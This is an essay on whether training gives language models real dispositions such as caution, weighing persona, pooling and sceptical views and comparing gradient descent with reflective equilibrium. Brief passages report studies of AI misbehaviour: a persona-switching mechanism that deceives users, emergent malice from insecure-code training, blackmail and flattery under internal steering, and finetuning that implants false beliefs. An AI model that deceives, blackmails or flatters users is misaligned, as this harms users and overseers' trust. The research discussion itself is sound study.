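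An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which persona the model runs. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character is lying, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. A stable tendency could therefore belong to the switching mechanism rather than to any character the model learned from text.

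In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide between a probability puzzle and a script for poisoning a city's water. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to complete it. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the experiment, the pretrained version usually gave heads and tails about 50% each. Post-training had therefore affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result favours either reading much. They expect that much longer post-training could make assistants less like personas, though they didn't notice this happening in 2025.

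Some also question whether the Assistant is a character like any other. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts a debate over how playing the Assistant differs from playing John F. Kennedy. Kennedy existed independently of any model, but the Assistant may be only the model's conception of it. The alternative view is that the model is modelling itself rather than playing a role.

### Can the account be fitted to any result?

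A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that they could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning developers who don't know better, so if training on it had made models careless but not malicious, that too would have looked like a success for the theory.

One author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, because the model fills in only a few lines and these always contain a vulnerability, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training. In the invented example, if a careless character would write the flawed code 50% of the time instead of 10%, carelessness becomes the leading hypothesis at 68%, but the probability of malice still rises from 2% to 17%.

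The reader wanted predictions registered in advance, though they conceded that the bird names would be harder to explain the other way round. The demand is reasonable, because nobody has measured the probabilities behind the inference, and someone who already knows the result can choose them to fit. The theory does make some predictions that developers could test. For example, Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to say "I don't know" when asked about confidential instructions it can see will make it more willing to lie in general, while training it to say "I can't say" will not.

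Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, showed that the spread of a behaviour can be predicted numerically. They trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the rates in the fifth fairly well for unsafe answers (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) and very well for flattery (0.94). The paper uses "persona" to mean only a consistent pattern of behaviour, and the line would predict these rates equally well if the models had learned no characters. Updating only the last three layers of a network also made unsafe behaviour spread less than updating only the first three. The character account doesn't predict this, since the training examples are the same and imply the same things about the Assistant.

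Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the idea that a model has a default character that influences all the others. If it does, habits trained under a prompt that evokes something close to the default should spread widely to other prompts, while habits trained under a prompt that evokes a very different character should stay tied to that prompt. Before finetuning, they measured how far the model's average internal state under each prompt was from its default one. They then trained 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins. The greater the distance, the more closely the habit stayed tied to its prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

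In a direct intervention, they first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default. Flattery learned under that prompt then spread much further. The gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under other prompts fell from 26 to 5.6 percentage points. This is the kind of advance prediction the critic asked for, but the pooling view could also explain it. If the default context resembles most other contexts, training close to it should influence more of them, whether or not what they share is a character.

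## The case that models learn only shallow regularities

The pooling view and the character view both assume that training leaves something general in the weights. Sceptics, who hold the shallow-regularity view, doubt this. They think "caution" is only an observer's name for the many local links that produce careful answers. They have four arguments, each based on a different premise.

### Training rewards only a match

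Pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, so training need not produce beliefs or concern for the outcome. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) collects several versions of this argument. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for example, calls a language model an impressive statistical algorithm that doesn't think, and the psychologist Gary Marcus compares such systems to autocomplete.

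The argument depends on the premise that training produces only what it rewards. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, so training doesn't guarantee anything beyond a match with the training data. But learning something more may be the easiest way to achieve that match. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Training rewarded only the prediction of moves, yet a separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

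Saying that a model is "just" predicting words also confuses levels of description. Shevlin's example is how people sense temperature. We can describe what the sense is for, how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry them, and none of these descriptions makes the others false.

The argument is harder to answer when it is limited to what models say about themselves. People constantly write about their feelings and values, so a model trained on their text would talk about its own values whether or not it had any. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model's claim to be careful is therefore weak evidence that it is, and what it does before an irreversible action is better evidence.

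Human habits don't fit the premise either. Parents teach a child to look both ways by praising or scolding what they can see, the turn of the head. Most children still learn something about traffic, and later check before stepping onto a cycle path, though nobody trained them to. A few may learn only to turn their heads. We could identify them by watching how they behave at an unfamiliar road, but not by knowing what their parents rewarded.

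### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that answers every conceivable question by retrieving a stored reply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the machine's common name, Blockhead. Its conversation could match a thoughtful person's, although it would only be looking up replies. If a lookup table could give every cautious answer, such answers alone can't show that a model is cautious.

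This point about evidence is sound, but it applies to language models only if they work like the table, and no model could literally do that. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion weights could store only about 450 gigabytes of specific data, by the estimate of Morris and colleagues.

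Sceptics can fall back on a compressed version, in which the model stores a great deal of text and stretches it to new cases with local shortcuts. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, contrasts table look-up with representation and gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for the latter. A map of Toronto illustrates them:

- The map carries information about the streets, so knowing the map reduces uncertainty about them.
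- Its owner can use that information to navigate, and not merely use the paper to soak up spilled milk.
- Using the information makes the owner's behaviour robust, even in situations that never actually arise.
- The map plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

A representation can explain behavior even when the behavior fails. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and the map still explains where they end up. Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do. For caution, the third condition matters most, because a shortcut works only near the stored cases.

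The Othello model passed one test of this kind. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers trained the model without any games that began with one particular move. It played those games as well as the others, so it can't have relied on a table of games. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a later analysis suggesting that the model uses thousands of one-off rules, rather than a few principles, to choose a move from the board position. A language model's caution could likewise apply across a very wide range of situations without coming from a single tendency.

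Some human habits also work like a lookup table. An adult who says that seven eights are 56 usually retrieves the answer instead of calculating it. But a driver who slows down without thinking on an unfamiliar icy road isn't retrieving a response stored for that road. Block's argument is therefore a reason to ask how far each unreflective habit extends, but not to dismiss such habits in general.

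### One model, many characters

A model can play a cautious doctor and, a minute later, a reckless gambler. Shanahan, an AI researcher, describes such role play as involving a distribution of characters instead of one fixed character. Sceptics infer that the caution belongs to the fictional doctor and that the model has no traits of its own.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and denies that even the character persists through a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss his argument in *What's it like to be a chat?*. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia the next, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, since doctors who pass on detailed notes are still different people.

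Keeling and Street reply that the copies of a model have identical weights, so they respond to the transcript in the same way. The copies are more like two doctors who share all their memories and dispositions. This reply places the continuity in the weights, as the pooling view does, but it doesn't cover services that switch between different models during a conversation. Keeling and Street themselves think the user and the model create the character together, as players do in *Dungeons and Dragons*. Their view makes the character real within a conversation, but it doesn't explain why similar traits appear in conversations with other users.

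The sceptic assumes that a trait which varies with the role belongs only to the role. Human habits also vary with roles. A nurse who checks every dose at work may never read a contract at home, and people would still call the nurse careful at work. Shevlin adds that role play normally requires an actor with real intentions. A sceptic can answer that a model stitches together common tropes, like players of the surrealist game "exquisite corpse", who each add to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this description fits early models better than today's assistants, which keep a fairly consistent personality while searching the web and using tools.

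The model still differs greatly from the nurse, because one sentence in a prompt can reverse a model's apparent trait, while no sentence would make the nurse careless about doses. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different outputs. Neither reply fully satisfies defenders, because the first gives up a disposition that spans conversations, and the second keeps one, but it is a disposition to please rather than to be careful.

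### The Aristotelian argument

Zare grants more than the other sceptics. Models have internal representations of emotion concepts, and researchers who altered these in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed how often it resorted to blackmail or flattery. Zare also accepts that reinforcement learning changes a model's dispositions. The argument is that this falls short of character, which Zare, following Aristotle, understands as a stable organisation of emotional dispositions belonging to an agent. Character requires three further things:

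1. **Bodily regulation.** Some internal variable must matter to the system's continued operation and shape what it does. The body need not be biological. A robot's battery would qualify, because the robot can't ignore a flat battery, whereas a model can ignore a sentence about one.
2. **Continuity over time.** The agent must register events as its own and let them change its expectations and commitments. This is how repeated encounters with fear can turn into courage.
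3. **An integrated self-model.** The agent needs a lasting organisation that keeps track of its abilities, history and commitments. Its values must be part of this organisation and not just instructions that another prompt could replace.

The argument depends on the premise that an emotion belongs to an agent, rather than merely occurring in a system, only if all three conditions hold. Zare says that the necessity of these conditions has been argued for but not demonstrated. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion is only about character. A model with nothing at stake for itself could still reliably check before irreversible actions in every kind of situation. The argument therefore supports the view that training leaves something out, but it doesn't show that what training produces is shallow.

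The second condition also raises a problem about people, such as the adult who avoids ledges because of a forgotten childhood fear. Keeling and Street use the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, on which overlapping chains of cause and effect make the adult psychologically continuous with the child, even without recall. If continuity required recall, the habit would not be part of the adult's character. Zare can avoid this result by appealing to a more basic continuity, the moment-to-moment registering of oneself in perception and movement, on which autobiographical memory may depend. The adult has this continuity and current models don't, but then the difference between them is no longer whether they remember what happened.

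Zare proposes testing part of the argument by giving an AI agent a budget that really runs out, such as a fixed number of tool uses, and checking whether this reorganises the agent's plans in a way that merely describing a budget does not.

### Replies from the pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists hold that to have a mental state is to have the right pattern of dispositions, and they reject the search for something behind the behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe several versions of this view in *AI Wellbeing*. They cite Gilbert Ryle for behaviourism, the view that only dispositions to behave count. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. For example, someone who wants to keep their data and believes that a disk has no backup will tend to copy the files, ask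 questions and refuse to wipe it. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences. On his view, a system with the dispositions to behave and think but no experiences would be a borderline believer.

To a dispositionalist, it does not matter that the pattern came from matching text. Variation between roles does matter, because it is part of the pattern. A complete lookup table is a difficult case because it would have every disposition to behave that a thoughtful person has. A dispositionalist must either accept that the table has beliefs or add a requirement about how it produces its answers. No real model is such a table, so this is more of a problem for the theory than for its application to models.

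According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, interpretationists hold roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this view attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely, since a thermometer, for instance, might turn out to have beliefs. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Daniel Dennett answers that the attribution counts only if it explains more than treating the thing as a physical system or an artefact would.

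By that standard, interpretationism doesn't automatically support attributing desires to models. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to attribute plans and goals to coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and revise what failed. However, users set these agents' goals, and each session starts blank. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that post-training creates prompt-sensitive tendencies rather than real deliberation about norms. If competing tendencies explain the behaviour better than a coherent set of desires does, an interpretationist should side with the sceptic. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

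Mental concepts also differ in how much they depend on the underlying mechanism. Shevlin points out that some people report no mental imagery but can still solve puzzles about rotated objects. Nobody concludes that they have an unusual kind of imagery, so the concept of imagery must require a particular mechanism. Belief seems less tied to a mechanism, because people attribute it on the basis of stable behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly holds that ordinary practice gives a basis, open to later correction, for attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, but urges more caution about consciousness.

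In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This definition leaves open whether the system really believes anything.

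Even simple mechanisms can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape, and Block's table would have as many quasi-beliefs as a person. Attributing quasi-beliefs to a model therefore doesn't show whether it has a general tendency or a collection of shortcuts. But the term lets both sides stop arguing about the word "belief" and ask how far the pattern of behavior extends and what produces it.

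### Four tests both sides could accept

Suppose developers train a model on examples in which an assistant checks before deleting files that have no backup. The two sides would expect different results from four tests:

| Test | Sceptics predict | Defenders predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reach to unlike situations | Caution fades as the wording and subject move away from files | Caution appears wherever an action is irreversible |
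| Specificity to one trait | Stock phrases spread, or the model hesitates about everything | Caution about irreversible actions changes most |
| Persistence under challenge | Caution gives way once enough text in the context points the other way | Caution withstands pressure but yields to relevant facts |
| A single internal cause | Different internal links carry caution in different subjects | Changing one internal state changes caution in all of them |

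The most informative test cases are actions that either resemble the training examples or are irreversible, but not both. Deleting a file that has three backups resembles the examples but is harmless, while felling a 300-year-old tree has little in common with them except that nobody can undo it. Sceptics should expect the training to increase the model's caution more about the file than about the tree, and defenders should expect the opposite. Both sides need to agree beforehand on a measure of resemblance, such as shared words or subject matter. Otherwise a sceptic could count irreversibility as a resemblance, and the two sides would again be describing the same result in different words, as with Domingos's theorem. Researchers also need to test the model before the training, because it may already be cautious about felling old trees.

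Wu and colleagues used a specificity test to distinguish a trained belief from a generally gloomy tone. Here, the model should become more careful about irreversible actions without becoming equally hesitant about choosing a font. Defenders disagree, however, about whether other traits should change too. If training selects a character, other traits common in careful people, such as punctuality, should also increase. The pooling view predicts this only if the contexts share something that training can pick up. If several traits changed together, the result would therefore be hard to interpret unless each side had listed the traits in advance.

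A model can also keep repeating a stock phrase when challenged, so a test of persistence needs two kinds of challenge. In one, the user angrily insists that the model go ahead with an action that could destroy data. In the other, the user shows that a backup exists. A model disposed to be careful about irreversible loss should change its response mainly in the second case.

Zare proposes a stricter test that acts on the model's internal state. Researchers push the state away from its usual position for some time, then stop and see whether it returns without the original prompt or reward cue. A return by itself shows nothing, since any system drifts back once the pushing stops. The test therefore needs a comparison model that behaves the same way in ordinary evaluations but acquired its behaviour differently, for example from a prompt instead of training. If both recover identically, the test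 can't tell them apart. Recovery also doesn't show that a disposition is good, because a bad one can be just as stable.

Two of the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models, and that Zare applies to emotions, can help test whether a disposition has a single internal cause. "Use" requires that altering the internal state changes behaviour systematically. "Uniformity" requires that one method of reading the state works across subjects. By these standards, if researchers found a state for caution using only prompts about files, they should be able to read and alter caution about medicines with the same method.

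The result could also be mixed, as it seems to be in the Othello model. One shared representation of irreversibility might inform thousands of separate rules about what to do. Dispositionalists could accept even a clear failure on this test, because they can count a pattern of behavior as a disposition even if it has many causes. But the disposition would then have no underlying state, and they would need another explanation of why its many responses occur together.

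## Loss minimization compared with reflective equilibrium

Training text is full of disagreement. Some writers recommend checking before an irreversible action, and others admire people who don't hesitate. People who notice such a conflict among their own views can settle it by reflecting. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how to do this, and comparing it with gradient descent shows which parts of reflection training can reproduce.

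### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea behind reflective equilibrium in 1955, for the rules of logic. As Freivogel (2023) recounts in *Virtuously Circular*, Goodman held that people justify rules and the inferences they accept by their agreement with each other. People amend a rule if it allows an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend.

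Suppose someone argues that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it has rained. This relies on the rule that "if A, then B" and "B" together give "A". But the same rule would prove that a dog is a cat, because every cat is an animal and the dog is an animal. So they drop the rule, and can no longer treat the conclusion about rain as certain.

John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgments, made when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that account for these judgments. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes how the person then goes back and forth, adjusting judgments or principles wherever the two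 conflict, until they agree.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls. A person might hold the principle that whatever a majority decides is just. This fits many judgments, such as that people who lose a vote on parking rules should still obey them. But it also implies that a majority may ban a minority's religion, which most people firmly judge to be unjust. Either the judgment or the principle could be revised. Rawls keeps the judgment and limits the principle, so that basic liberties come before majority decisions. The new principle explains why the parking vote is binding and the ban isn't. It also covers cases the person may never have considered, such as a majority's ban on the opposition party.

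In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only finds principles that match their initial judgments and makes minor corrections. Rawls favoured the wide version, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. For example, a theory of why people should obey the result of a vote might hold that voting treats citizens as equals, which also counts against letting a majority ban a religion. Norman Daniels added that background theories need some support independent of the judgments they are used to justify. If the person believed the theory only because they already opposed the ban, it would give them no further reason to oppose it.

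### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer program. A topic is a fixed set of sentences, together with a list of which sentences imply which. The person's commitments *C* are the sentences they accept, and these may conflict. A theory *T* is a consistent set of principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The program scores each combination:

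$$Z = 0.35\,A + 0.55\,S + 0.10\,F$$

Beisbart and colleagues chose these weights for their examples. Each of the three parts is at most 1.

- **Account** is $A = 1 - (D/N)^2$, where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. *D* adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
- **Systematicity** is $S = 1 - ((p-1)/c)^2$, where *p* is the number of principles and *c* the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with one principle scores 1.
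- **Faithfulness** is $F = 1 - (D_0/N)^2$, where $D_0$ counts the initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The program first holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. It then holds the theory fixed and picks the best commitments. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

One of their examples has seven abstract sentences whose logical relations happen to match those in the conflict over majority rule. In my invented wording, the majority principle is "Whatever a majority decides is just". The liberties principle is "A majority's law is just if it respects basic liberties, and any law that violates them is unjust".

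| Sentence | View at the start | Under the majority principle | Under the liberties principle | View at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liberties principle | none | false | true | accepts |
| The majority principle | accepts | true | false | rejects |
| A king's ban on a religion is unjust | accepts | open | true | accepts |
| A majority's ban on a religion is unjust | accepts | false | true | accepts |
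| A majority's parking rule is just | accepts | true | true | accepts |
| A majority's ban on the opposition party is just | none | true | false | rejects |
| A majority's conscription law is just | none | true | open | none |

**Choosing a theory.** The liberties principle scores higher than the majority principle, with a total of 0.982 against 0.940. Both have full systematicity, but the liberties principle accounts for the commitments better. It contradicts one starting commitment and has two implications on which the person has no view, so its *D* is 1.6 and its account score is 0.948. The majority principle has a *D* of 2.9 and an account score of 0.828. A theory that listed the three accepted verdicts on particular laws would have a higher account score (0.980), but it needs three principles for a content of four sentences, which lowers its systematicity to 0.75 and its total to 0.855.

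The person then revises their commitments. They still accept the majority principle, which contradicts their new theory. Keeping it would lower the total by 0.35/49 because of lower account, while giving it up lowers the total by 0.10/49 because of lower faithfulness, so they give it up. They also adopt the remaining implications of the theory. The total rises to 0.998, and neither step can raise it further.

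If faithfulness had carried more weight than account, the person would have kept the majority principle along with the contradiction. The weights therefore determine whether the method is too conservative, as Beisbart and colleagues point out.

They also prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends. It doesn't always end in a best state, because each step changes only one side. The process reached a best state from 95% of 500 random sets of starting commitments.

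There can also be more than one best state. Suppose the person starts without either principle and accepts the other five sentences in the table. The liberties principle and the majority principle then lead to equally good final states, and a random choice decides between them. In one of those states, the person accepts that a majority may ban a religion.

### What training does with conflicting examples

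Gradient descent can deal with conflict in several ways, depending on whether the contexts differ and what distinguishes them.

Take the simplest case, in which the same question appears 100 times in the training text. The answer is "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times, and nothing in the context indicates which will follow. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p)$$

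The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it is about 0.611 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Giving the majority answer a probability of 99% would raise it to 1.389. At 0.7, each "yes" example pushes the probability of "yes" up with a strength of 0.3, and each "no" example pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. With 70 "yes" examples and 30 "no" examples, the upward and downward pushes both total 21 and cancel. Training therefore leaves the model reproducing the disagreement.

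If the contexts differ, the model can keep both sides. In the model with 1,000 contexts, each prediction is the sum of a shared weight and a private one. Suppose the target is 0.5 in 700 contexts, meaning "check first", and −0.5 in the other 300, meaning "go ahead". As before, the shared weight always moves by the sum of what the private weights move by. Once the model fits every target, the shared weight must therefore satisfy

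$$w_0 = \sum_i (t_i - w_0) = 200 - 1{,}000\,w_0$$

where $t_i$ is the target in context *i*. This gives $w_0$ = 200/1,001, or about 0.20. The private weights are about 0.30 in the 700 contexts and −0.70 in the 300. The loss is zero, and every example has kept its own answer.

In a new context, the private weight is zero and the model predicts 0.20, the average of the targets. This is a weak lean towards checking, and none of the training examples contained such a lean.

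The model also learns the average first. With a learning rate of 0.001, the shared weight reaches 0.20 in a single step, but after 1,000 further steps the private weights are only about 63% of the way to their final values. If training stops early, the model gives something close to the average everywhere.

The result changes again if a recognisable feature separates the two sides. Suppose all 700 cautious contexts come from technical manuals and all 300 bold ones from adventure stories, and each kind of text has its own weight. The weights for manuals and stories then account for almost all of the model's prediction, and the shared weight ends near zero. The model predicts about 0.5 in a new manual, −0.5 in a new story, and 0 in a text of neither kind. People who reflect also sometimes settle a conflict by limiting a principle to certain cases. But they look for a relevant difference between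 the cases, whereas training will use any difference that helps prediction, including the typeface or the author's spelling.

### Where the two procedures differ

Formal reflective equilibrium is also optimization. The program of Beisbart and colleagues raises a score step by step without any understanding of majorities or religions, so objecting that training is only arithmetic is not enough to distinguish the two. The important differences are in what each procedure optimizes and what it may change in doing so.

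In pretraining, the targets are fixed and only the weights change. In reflective equilibrium, the starting commitments also constrain the result, which should be faithful to them, but the person can give them up. The person gave up the majority principle because it contradicted a theory that accounted for their other commitments. Gradient descent has no step that rejects a target for such a reason. An example may lose influence because others outnumber it or because the model already predicts it well, but neither is a reason to think the example wrong.

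Loss minimization and reflective equilibrium both favour simple solutions, but in different senses. Many settings of the weights fit all 1,000 conflicting targets exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 210, compared with 250 for the setting where the shared weight is zero. This preference follows from the starting point and the update rule, and the model still fits every example. In reflective equilibrium, the score explicitly includes systematicity, which rewards having few principles and can outweigh a commitment.

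The formal model also keeps the theory separate from the commitments so that it can compare them. The shared weight of 0.20 isn't a statement, and nothing compares it with the private weights. Large models do learn general statements from text, and these can affect how they learn from cases. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of a fictitious chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it on sample answers with more and more such words. The model picked up the habit more strongly than a GPT-4o that had not learned the descriptions. The experiment didn't test whether cases can also correct general statements, as reflective equilibrium requires.

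Finally, the two procedures have different end points. Reflective equilibrium ends when the person has no further reason to revise either their principles or their judgments about particular cases. Training can be complete, in the sense that no change in the weights would lower the loss, even if the model still answers the same question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, thinks "loss minimization" conflates two things. One is how well a model fits its training data. The other is harmony between the model and possible queries that were not in the data. The 1,000 conflicting contexts show the difference, because the training loss is zero but the answer in a new context suits neither side.

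Nesov suggests thinking of a concept as a smaller model that a word or name in the prompt calls up inside the large one. Training may not have prepared the concept for every situation where it comes up. For instance, the training data may teach caution about irreversible actions but include no case where waiting is irreversible too, such as a dying patient who could try an untested drug. Reflection could correct the answer in that case, change the concept to allow for such cases, or restrict it to situations where waiting is safe. The training loss contains no term for a case that isn't in the data, so the model's behavior there is a side effect of training on other examples.

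### How models settle contradictory claims

Real networks are more complex than these calculations, and they might still favour true claims over false ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Krestnikov measured preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all possible wrong ones. The usual method compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution, which is misleading. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten forms of an error. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct solution wins every one-to-one comparison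 even though the model has no overall preference for it. Under Krestnikov's measure, this model scores exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability. The usual comparison would have suggested a much stronger preference, since the correct solution won in 87.4% of pairs. Smaller models showed no preference on the same problems, but they also gave a lot of probability to solutions that never occurred, which could hide a small preference.

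When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any size in the main experiments. An exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the models ranked the correct solution higher in 55.6% of pairs. Original Wikipedia paragraphs also had no advantage over versions in which Krestnikov had replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the models ranked the error higher in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they did so in 90%.

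The first version of the paper claimed that models reject more complicated false rules more strongly, but Krestnikov withdrew this claim after the better measure showed no such trend. The predictability of the errors seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, correct solutions received about 55 to 57% of the probability when the errors were unpredictable, but only 43 to 45% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the error that the digit selected, so the models may have just become less sure of the right answer.

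These models are far smaller than chat assistants, and all the clean measurements come from mathematics. Within those limits, training somewhat weakens unsystematic errors, much as reflective equilibrium weakens unsystematic commitments, but it usually doesn't weaken a systematic falsehood.

Models can also learn which sources to rely on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) trained a model on definitions such as "xyz stands for Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data agreed with the definitions that had the first mark and contradicted those that had the second. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each mark, without any questions about them. When answering questions about the new names, the model relied more on definitions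 with the reliable mark. The effect was small, first appeared in models with a billion weights, and grew with model size.

This resembles the way people discount judgments made in poor conditions, and ordinary gradient descent was enough to produce it. But the model still absorbed some of the false definitions. On a more direct test, it learned definitions with an entirely new mark even better than those with the reliable mark, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

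An explicit warning has a limited effect too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes finetuning models on false documents that opened with a warning that someone had inserted them to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily identified the documents as false, but finetuning still strengthened the false belief. The warnings reduced this effect only for egregious falsehoods, and even that reduction disappeared when the documents also instructed the model to pretend they were true. The models could therefore identify a good reason to reject a text, but this didn't reliably prevent training from strengthening belief in it.

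Conflicts between texts in the context differ from conflicts in training because the weights don't change. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed this preference, so frequency can override credibility in context too.

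### Whether a model should be coherent

A pretrained model that contradicts itself may be doing exactly what its training requires. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that no norm of coherence applies to pretrained models, so they are neither rational nor irrational. On their account, a belief is defective if it is false, but a pretrained model's internal state is defective only if it predicts text badly. Since the text is incoherent, demanding coherence would go against the model's task. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, and are irrational if their beliefs contradict each other.

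Hofweber and colleagues think that finetuning a model for truthfulness makes truth a standard for its states, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. But the model still has its old task of modelling its data. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or succeeding at that task, and its answers alone don't show which.

Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's confidence in a claim by its probability of answering "yes", divided by its combined probability of answering "yes" or "no". In the example with 100 answers, this gives a confidence of 0.7. But that number is only how often writers said "yes", and if they were inconsistent, the model could also give more than 50% to the opposite claim. In related experiments with controlled training data, Hofweber and colleagues found that a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the data was. They take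 this largely as evidence that rational norms affect models, but a model that merely reproduces frequencies would show the same pattern.

Their argument is about what we may demand of a model, not what training can produce. A pretrained model could be coherent even if it had no obligation to be, for example because each author it learned from was fairly consistent. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it looks, because those who wrote the training text lived in the same coherent world.

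Brophy draws a more favourable comparison between wide reflective equilibrium and the whole process of turning a pretrained model into an assistant. In this comparison, pretraining text supplies the raw moral judgments. Human ratings of answers filter them, much as reflective equilibrium keeps only the judgments a person makes when calm and informed. The model's learned behaviour corresponds to principles, and written guidelines correspond to background theories. Adversarial testing then finds cases where these elements conflict, and developers use the results in further training.

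Brophy also describes where the comparison fails. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the results. Brophy objects that the principles are usually fixed, so a convincing case can't change them. When genuine reflection does happen, the designers do it, not the model. This supports the critic's reply to premise 5, that training relies on other people's reflection instead of replacing it. Developers could reward coherence directly, but they would still have to choose which sources of incoherence to remove.

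### Agreement is not yet justification

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think the judgments people start with are credible. If they aren't, the result may be only a coherent fiction. Someone who starts out convinced that random killing is required could adjust their other views to fit. The formal model's final state in which a majority may ban a religion is a milder example.

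Defenders of the wide version reply that such a person would have to consider many arguments and independently supported theories. This makes a perverse result less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Freivogel adds that coherence should involve more than consistency and mutual support, and suggests virtues that philosophers value in scientific theories, such as simplicity and broad scope. But a false principle can have these virtues too, as the majority principle does.

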